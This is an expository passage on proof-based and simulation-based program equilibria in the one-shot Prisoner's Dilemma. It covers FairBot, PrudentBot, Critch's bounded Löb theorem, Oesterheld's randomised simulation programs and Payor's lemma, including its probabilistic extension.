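FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot, the program that always cooperates. It gets 2 from this, but it could get 3 by defecting, with no risk of retaliation. Near the end of the April 2013 workshop, according to MIRI's *Robust Cooperation* (2014), a history of the result, Christiano came up with a program that avoids this loss. PrudentBot cooperates if both of these conditions hold, and otherwise defects:

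- PA proves that the opponent cooperates with PrudentBot.
- PA+1 proves that the opponent defects against DefectBot, the program that always defects.

The first condition makes PrudentBot unexploitable, as it does FairBot. The second rules out CooperateBot, which cooperates even with DefectBot.

The second condition uses a stronger system to avoid the difficulty that A1 had with the two registers. FairBot defects against DefectBot because PA has no proof that DefectBot cooperates. To prove that no such proof exists, PA would have to prove its own consistency, whereas PA+1 has PA's consistency as an axiom. If both conditions used PA, PrudentBot would not cooperate even with a copy of itself.

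PrudentBot treats an opponent that passes the second check just as FairBot would. PA can also prove that FairBot passes, because checking a particular proof in PA+1 is only a calculation. The circular argument for two FairBots then also applies to PrudentBot and FairBot, and to two PrudentBots. The table gives the payoffs, with the row program's payoff first.

| | CooperateBot | DefectBot | FairBot | PrudentBot |
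|---|---|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | 2, 2 | 0, 3 | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| DefectBot | 3, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| FairBot | 2, 2 | 1, 1 | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| PrudentBot | 3, 0 | 1, 1 | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |

Against each of these four opponents, PrudentBot does at least as well as any of the other three programs would.

PrudentBot checks how its opponent would treat a third program, and Barasz and colleagues proved that it can't do without some check of this kind. Suppose a program's move depends only on what PA can prove about the opponent's move against that program, and suppose PA proves that the program cooperates with FairBot. Then PA also proves that FairBot cooperates in return. PA proves the same of CooperateBot, so the program can't distinguish them and must cooperate with both.

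### Should anyone defect against CooperateBot?

LaVictoire and colleagues caution against seeing FairBot's cooperation with CooperateBot as a virtue, as some readers will, because it is too tempting to think of CooperateBot as a trusting person. They offer a deliberately silly example. You have a cold and are deciding whether to go out and infect other people. The virus also has a "choice", since it could mutate and put you in hospital, where it would have a small chance of causing a full outbreak, though it almost certainly won't. On paper, you are in a Prisoner's Dilemma with the virus, and the virus is a CooperateBot, but hardly anyone would feel obliged to repay it by going out and infecting their friends.

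The example works because the payoffs already include everything you care about. If you cared about viruses as much as about healthy friends, according to the paper, the payoffs would be different and the game would not be a Prisoner's Dilemma. Most people are reluctant to take advantage of a trusting person, probably for the same reason. The paper also says that a virus able to predict its host's behaviour and mutate accordingly would be a different case, and that you might well negotiate with it.

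No program, including PrudentBot, is the best possible, because for any program X somebody could write an opponent that cooperates with everyone except X. Barasz and colleagues looked for a weaker sense in which PrudentBot might be optimal among what they call modal agents, programs whose moves depend only on what is provable about the opponent's moves against them and against simpler modal agents. One obstacle was TrollBot, which cooperates only with programs that provably cooperate with DefectBot. CooperateBot gets 2 against TrollBot, while PrudentBot gets 1. They thought nobody should expect to encounter a TrollBot in practice, but they found no formal way to exclude such cases.

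### What the programs would need

FairBot and PrudentBot cannot run as defined, because each uses an oracle that determines whether PA proves a given statement, and no computer can do that in every case. LaVictoire and colleagues treated the oracle as a convenience and wrote that all their theorems have versions for programs that search only for proofs up to a certain length. They were right about FairBot, as the next section explains. Critch and colleagues were less sure that existing results in logic cover all the modal agents, and PrudentBot has proved difficult. Duclaux and colleagues constructed a version of PrudentBot with a limit on proof length, and found that whether it cooperates with FairBot and with copies of itself depends on an open question about how long certain proofs of consistency have to be.

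The programs also need a perfectly reliable exchange of source code. When LaVictoire and colleagues ask whether their results imply that intelligent, rational agents will cooperate in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, they answer "no, not yet". They see only the slightest analogy between access to source code and people's sometimes impressive ability to read each other. They think governments and corporations may be closer to the programs, but that applying the results to them wouldn't be straightforward either. LaVictoire described the programs to MIRI as "a toy universe" for studying decision theory, and saw in them at least a hint that good communication could bring about cooperation without the usual costs of enforcement and punishment.

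The authors hoped that the results might extend to agents that reason with probabilities, to the extent that such agents still rely on deduction. MIRI later moved from proofs to probabilistic prediction. According to the post *Prediction Based Robust Cooperation*, the new framework partly overcame the Löbian obstacle because Löb's theorem doesn't affect it, but it also lost the "Löbian handshakes" that had made programs like FairBot cooperate. The researchers had to look for another way to get cooperation.

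### Simulations that stop at random

In *Robust program equilibrium*, Oesterheld (2018) went back to simulation and found a simple way to end the regress. His program cooperates outright with a small probability ε. Otherwise it simulates the opponent's program playing against it and copies the opponent's move. When two of these programs meet, each program in the chain of simulations has a probability ε of being the last. With ε at 10%, the chain has ten programs on average. The last one cooperates, the one before it copies that move, and so on back to the start, so both players cooperate.

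The drawback is that the program sometimes cooperates with a defector. With the payoffs used here, DefectBot averages 1 + 2ε against it. If ε is below one half, this is less than the 2 that a cooperative program gets, so submitting DefectBot is the worse choice.

Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2025), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, prefer simulation because it may be impossible to prove anything useful about the output of an opponent that is a large neural network, but anyone who has the network can run it. Critch and colleagues argue that critics overstate how much computation proof search needs. A search that tried the right proof first would finish in a fraction of a second, and real proof-search software uses heuristics to get closer to this. This reply helps with opponents like FairBot, whose code is easy to reason about, but not much with neural networks.

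With three players, Oesterheld's program would have to simulate two opponents, each of which would simulate two more, and for small ε the simulations multiply faster than they end. Cooper and colleagues solve this problem by fixing the depth in advance. All the programs read one shared list of random numbers, and the position of the first number below ε determines how many rounds of an imaginary repeated game a program simulates. The simulating program gives each program it simulates the same list with some entries removed from the front, which puts that program in an earlier round. The programs can then punish a player who defected in an earlier round, as players do in a real repeated game.

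With the shared list, such programs can sustain any outcome that the players could reach together, provided that each player gets more than the others could limit it to. Cooper and colleagues show that programs without the list can't sustain all of these outcomes, using an example in which three pirates divide 30 gold pieces. If all cooperate, each gets 10. A pirate who defects alone gets 14 and leaves the others nothing, unless both of the others hire lawyers, in which case everyone gets 9. Suppose one pirate's program defects with probability 3/4, using a random number that stays the same in all the simulations. Each of the other programs independently detects the defection only 3/4 of the time, so quite often only one of them hires a lawyer. The defector averages more than 10 whatever punishment the others choose. Cooper and colleagues proved that no simulation-based programs can keep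 all three pirates cooperating here, apart from programs that punish by refusing to halt.

The difficulty doesn't arise in games where each player's move changes everyone's payoff by a fixed amount. The Prisoner's Dilemma in this section is such a game because cooperating always lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by 2.

A simulation-based program might meet a proof-based one. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) shows that Oesterheld's simulation-based program and FairBot cooperate, and the proof again uses Löb's theorem. If PA proves that Oesterheld's program cooperates, FairBot cooperates. If FairBot cooperates, so does Oesterheld's program, either outright or by copying FairBot. So if PA proves that Oesterheld's program cooperates, then it does, which is the hypothesis of Löb's theorem.

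The original PrudentBot defects against Oesterheld's program because that program cooperates with DefectBot with probability ε and so fails PrudentBot's second check. If PrudentBot instead requires only a proof that the opponent defects against DefectBot with probability at least 1 − ε, the two cooperate. CliqueBot still defects against all of these programs.

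## Cooperation with limited proof length, and proofs without the Löb sentence

FairBot's search through all possible proofs ends only if it finds one. Against DefectBot there is no proof to find, so a real FairBot would search forever and never defect unless it had a limit on proof length. LaVictoire and colleagues asserted without proof that cooperation is still possible with such a limit. Critch (2016) proved it for FairBot and a broad class of similar programs in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, and a journal version followed in 2019. He looked for the result largely because Christiano, one of the 2014 authors, believed it should exist.

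### What a proof costs

Let □ₖX mean "X has a proof of at most k characters." Critch counts characters because a three-line proof can still contain a line too long for any computer to store. He writes numbers in binary, so the number k takes up about lg k characters, where lg is the logarithm to base 2. For example, 10^100 takes up 333 characters.

The rules for the box now have a price in characters.

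- Distribution: a proof of X → Y and a proof of X combine into a proof of Y. Its length is the sum of the two lengths plus a constant.
- Necessitation: if X has a proof of at most k characters, the system proves □ₖX.
- Inner necessitation: if X has a proof of at most k characters, then □ₖX has a proof of at most E(k) characters. The function E measures how much longer it takes to write out the check of a proof than to write the proof.
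- Specialisation, a rule that the unlimited proof did not need: one fixed proof that a statement holds for every k yields a proof for any particular k. The length of the new proof is at most a constant times lg k, because the main extra cost is writing down k.

### The bounded Löb sentence

Let p(k) be a statement about a number k, and let f(k) be a limit on proof length. Suppose the system proves that, for every k,

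if p(k) has a proof of at most f(k) characters, then p(k).

Critch's theorem states that if f(k) eventually exceeds E(c × lg k) for every constant c, then there is a threshold K such that the system proves p(k) for every k above K. Critch expects E(k) to be roughly proportional to k in a well-designed system, in which case f only has to grow faster than lg k.

The proof uses a Löb sentence with a limit in it, ψ(k):

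"If ψ(k) has a proof of at most g(k) characters, then p(k)."

This has the form of the Santa Claus sentence, with "has a short proof" in place of "is true". But Critch obtains ψ(k) from a general lemma about self-reference, and the paper doesn't mention Curry or Santa Claus.

Critch chooses the limit g and a second limit h so that lg k ≪ g(k) and E(g(k)) ≪ h(k) ≪ f(k), where a ≪ b means that b eventually exceeds every fixed multiple of a. If E is proportional to its input and f(k) = k, then g(k) = (lg k)² and h(k) = (lg k)³ satisfy these conditions. When k = 10^100, g(k) is about 110,000 and h(k) is about 37 million. For large k, the argument then runs as follows.

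1. Suppose ψ(k) has a proof of at most g(k) characters. Since ψ(k) is equivalent to a conditional, that conditional has a proof too, longer by at most a multiple of lg k.
2. By inner necessitation, the first half of the conditional has a proof of at most E(g(k)) characters, which is less than h(k).
3. Together these give a proof of p(k) of at most g(k) + h(k) characters plus a multiple of lg k. The total is less than f(k).
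4. By the hypothesis of the theorem, p(k) holds.
5. So if ψ(k) has a proof of at most g(k) characters, then p(k). This is ψ(k) itself, and the system has now proved it for all large k in a single proof of fixed length.
6. For any particular k, specialisation turns this into a proof of ψ(k) whose length is at most a multiple of lg k, which is less than g(k). So ψ(k) meets its own condition, and p(k) follows.

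The function g must be chosen so that g(k) is at least the length of the proof of ψ(k) found in step 6. It must also be small enough that the proof of p(k) in step 3 cannot exceed f(k), since the hypothesis does not apply to longer proofs. The growth condition on f guarantees that some g meets both requirements.

### FairBot with a limit

FairBot with limit k cooperates if it finds a proof of at most k characters that its opponent cooperates with it. Let p(k) be "FairBot with limit k cooperates with its copy", and let f(k) = k. The hypothesis of the theorem then describes the program's code, so the two copies cooperate whenever k is above the threshold. With a tiny limit, such as ten characters, they defect because no useful proof is that short.

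Critch reports that he had seen dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists try to predict this outcome, and that all were wrong at first, himself included. He also counted people as wrong if they predicted cooperation for a bad reason, such as that cooperating would be better for both. This is an anecdote, with no record of whom he asked or how, and the 95% figure from his later talks is not much more formal.

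A mistake in the 2022 paper by Critch and colleagues is better evidence that these programs mislead experts. One exercise, marked "easy", is about a program that defects if it can prove "if this program cooperates, then its opponent defects". The paper's answer was that the program cooperates with CooperateBot. Duclaux and colleagues proved that, with a large enough limit on proof length, it defects against everybody. Adding one line to a proof that the program defects gives a proof of the conditional, since a conditional with a false first half is true. The program would find that proof and defect. So by the bounded version of Löb's theorem, it does defect, whatever the opponent is like.

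The theorem also covers some programs that randomise. Suppose each program cooperates with probability q if it proves that the other cooperates with probability at least q. Critch and colleagues showed that when the limit on proof length is large enough, both cooperate with probability at least 2q − 1, which is 90% if q is 95%.

The most general result in the 2016 paper is about agents that Critch calls G-fair. An agent with limit k is G-fair if it provably cooperates whenever there is a proof of at most k + G(ℓ) characters that its opponent cooperates with it, where ℓ is the length of the opponent's code. The allowance G(ℓ) is needed because the opponent may have a far larger limit written into its code, and a proof about the opponent has to include that number. If G grows fast enough, any two G-fair agents cooperate once both their limits are above some threshold, even if their limits differ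 and their code is quite different. When E is proportional to its input, an allowance of 7ℓ² is enough.

Critch saw a problem here for causal decision theory, which evaluates an action by what it causes. Suppose two FairBots run in separate rooms and print their moves at the same moment. Neither move can affect the other, so by the theory's standard each program seems to do better by printing "defect". But defecting would be better only if the other FairBot still cooperated, and FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

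### How large is large enough?

Nobody has computed the threshold. Critch's proof shows only that one exists, and so does the version by Duclaux and colleagues, who checked the bounded theorem in Lean for one proof system. Critch and colleagues had assumed that E is proportional to its input. Duclaux and colleagues proved a weaker bound, a polynomial of degree 16, which took 96,000 of their roughly 159,000 lines. The weaker bound is enough because the argument applies E only to proofs that are very short compared with k.

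It does suggest a very high threshold, though. With such a bound, the argument needs k to exceed (lg k)^16, and k only stays above that value from around 3 × 10^32, even if we ignore all the constants. No computer could search through every text of that length. The figure probably reflects the method of proof more than FairBot itself, since two FairBots will cooperate at any limit within which a proof exists. Critch and colleagues conjectured that two FairBots with a well-guided search could finish and cooperate on an ordinary retail computer, and listed this as an open problem. The Lean work doesn't settle it, because it shows what the programs would do without running them.

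### A proof that refers to itself

Critch was not happy with ψ as an explanation, because its meaning is hard to relate to the agents. In *Open technical problem* (2022), he asked for a proof of Löb's theorem in which the *proof* refers to itself, on this pattern:

1. This proof is a proof of C.
2. Therefore □C.
3. By assumption, □C → C.
4. Therefore C.

Critch's reason was that people rarely meet sentences that refer only to themselves, but often meet self-referential documents. A contract, for example, can mention "this agreement" without confusing anyone. One can already use Löb's theorem to construct a self-referential proof, but Critch wanted to use such a proof to establish the theorem, without a Löb sentence.

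He and his co-authors had in mind using it for a "cooperative affidavit" between two institutions. Each institution has inspected the other and found that the other will cooperate once it knows its counterpart will. Both then sign a prediction that they will cooperate, with the inspection records cited as evidence. Anyone at either institution can read it, conclude that the other side will cooperate, and act accordingly, which makes the prediction true. The affidavit relies on the inspections and the institutions' existing policies. It is not a contract and adds no means of enforcement.

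In programming, the Y combinator, which Curry called the paradoxical combinator, takes a function f and returns a value x such that x = f(x). Programmers can use it to write recursive functions without naming them. Logicians often read a type as a statement and a program of that type as a proof of the statement. On this reading, the Y combinator would prove any statement A from the trivial statement A → A, which is Curry's paradox. Löb's theorem instead requires □A → A, where □A is the type of *source code* for a program of type A. So if we can write a program that turns source code for an A into an A, we can get an A. Jason Gross, Jack Gallagher and Fallenstein have proved versions of the theorem in Agda, a programming language built on this correspondence between types and statements.

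### Payor's lemma

James Payor found a shorter proof of cooperation by changing the hypothesis of Löb's theorem. His lemma states that if PA proves □(□x → x) → x, then PA proves x. The lemma's proof has six lines, each of which PA proves.

| Line | PA proves | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | x → (□x → x) | a conditional follows from its second half |
| 2 | □x → □(□x → x) | necessitation and distribution, on 1 |
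| 3 | □(□x → x) → x | hypothesis |
| 4 | □x → x | chaining 2 and 3 |
| 5 | □(□x → x) | necessitation, on 4 |
| 6 | x | modus ponens, on 3 and 5 |

This proof uses neither a Löb sentence nor inner necessitation. Line 4 is Löb's hypothesis for x, so x would follow from Löb's theorem at that point, but Payor's hypothesis lets us finish without the theorem.

The lemma needs agents that act on □(□x → x), whereas FairBot acts on a proof that its opponent cooperates. In *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem* (2023), Critch applies the lemma to three agents, each with its own proof system. Let x be "all three cooperate", and let □x mean that all three systems prove x. Each agent cooperates if its system proves □x → x. Together, their code gives □(□x → x) → x, so by the lemma all three cooperate. *Payor's Lemma in Natural Language*, also by Critch, reads □x → x as "the group is trustworthy",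 meaning that if the group verifies that it will cooperate, it will. The agents cooperate because they have verified that the group is trustworthy, without first having to verify that it will cooperate.

Critch estimates that this shortens the proof of cooperation from around 18 lines to 6. But the 18 lines include a proof of Löb's theorem. Someone who takes the theorem as known needs only a few lines for FairBot as well.

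Payor himself became less sure that he had avoided Löb. In *Some constructions for proof-based cooperation without Löb* (2023), he describes several related designs and then admits that "the core mechanism really does echo Löb's theorem". One of them uses a statement X that is equivalent to □(X → A), and he shows that it yields a proof of Löb's theorem:

- Suppose PA proves □A → A.
- If X holds, then so does □X, by inner necessitation, because X is equivalent to a statement about provability.
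- If X holds, □(X → A) holds too, so □A follows, and therefore A.
- PA has now proved X → A. By necessitation it proves □(X → A), which is equivalent to X, and A follows.

The resemblance arises because the first line of the proof of Löb's theorem was □L ↔ □(□L → C), so □L is exactly such an X. Payor's lemma doesn't need this statement because the agents' own code supplies the circularity. He later added that he still thinks these designs are better founded in some way, but that he can't yet explain how.

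### PrudentBot again

A two-player program in Payor's style cooperates if PA proves "if PA proves that this program cooperates, then its opponent cooperates". Two copies cooperate by Payor's lemma. The program defects against DefectBot, although PA can't prove that it does. The conditional is trivially true if PA doesn't prove that the program cooperates, but PA can't prove that it *doesn't* prove something, since this would amount to proving its own consistency.

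This makes it hard to build a PrudentBot in the same style. The natural design adds a second check, that PA proves "if PA proves that this program defects, then its opponent defects". The check screens out CooperateBot and avoids the somewhat arbitrary test against DefectBot. But it also fails when the opponent is FairBot or a copy of the program, so the program defects against both. Even if PA proved that the program defects, these opponents would defect only because their own searches had found nothing, and PA can't prove that a search finds nothing. The original PrudentBot avoids this problem by running its second check in PA+1.

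With a limit on proof length, a stronger system is no longer the natural remedy, because any particular failed search is finite and the system can prove that it fails. But that proof can be longer than the search's own limit, as an example from Duclaux and colleagues shows. Their AntiBot looks for a proof of at most k characters that it defects against itself. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. Any proof it found would prove something false, so it finds none and defects. If its failure always came with a proof of at most k characters that it therefore defects, AntiBot would find that proof and cooperate, which is a contradiction.

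It is not known whether PrudentBot with limit k can find such a proof about FairBot's failed search against DefectBot. Finding one would mean that the system can prove, in about k characters, that no proof of about k characters leads to a contradiction. Harvey Friedman and Pavel Pudlák showed that the length of proofs of this kind must grow at least as fast as some positive power of k, but it is unknown whether about k characters can be enough.

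### Belief in place of proof

MIRI had lost the "Löbian handshakes" when it moved from proofs to probabilities, and Payor's lemma offered some hope of getting them back. Abram Demski's *Probabilistic Payor Lemma* (2023) replaces □x with "x has a probability above c", for some fixed c such as 90%. This weakens distribution, because if x → y and x both have probabilities above 90%, y is only guaranteed a probability above 80%. The proof of Löb's theorem fails under this weaker rule. All six lines of Payor's proof still hold, because it uses distribution only in line 2. There PA has proved the conditional, and a statement is never more probable than one it provably implies, so the conclusion's probability also stays above c.

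Demski considered this result provisional because he wasn't sure that a system could consistently contain the usual laws of probability and reason about its own probabilities in the way the proof requires. In *Self-Referential Probabilistic Logic Admits the Payor's Lemma* (2023), Yudhister Kumar argued that Christiano's probabilistic logic meets these requirements. In Kumar's version, each agent has its own threshold, and the group cooperates when the evidence that it will do so exceeds every member's threshold. He later added a note calling the post's framing "somewhat confused", though he stood by some of its core intuitions.

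Demski returned to the question in November 2025 with *Comparing Payor & Löb*. He considers cooperation based on Löb's theorem very fragile because it can depend on whether an agent reasons in PA or in PA+1, which should hardly matter to someone confident that both are sound. He thinks Payor's lemma is much more promising for agents that deal in probabilities. But Critch's agents follow a fixed strategy for a game in which cooperation has already been defined, and Demski could not yet turn the idea into a general decision procedure. In May 2026, LessWrong's *Payor's Lemma* page still described the lemma as "possibly" having a probabilistic generalisation.
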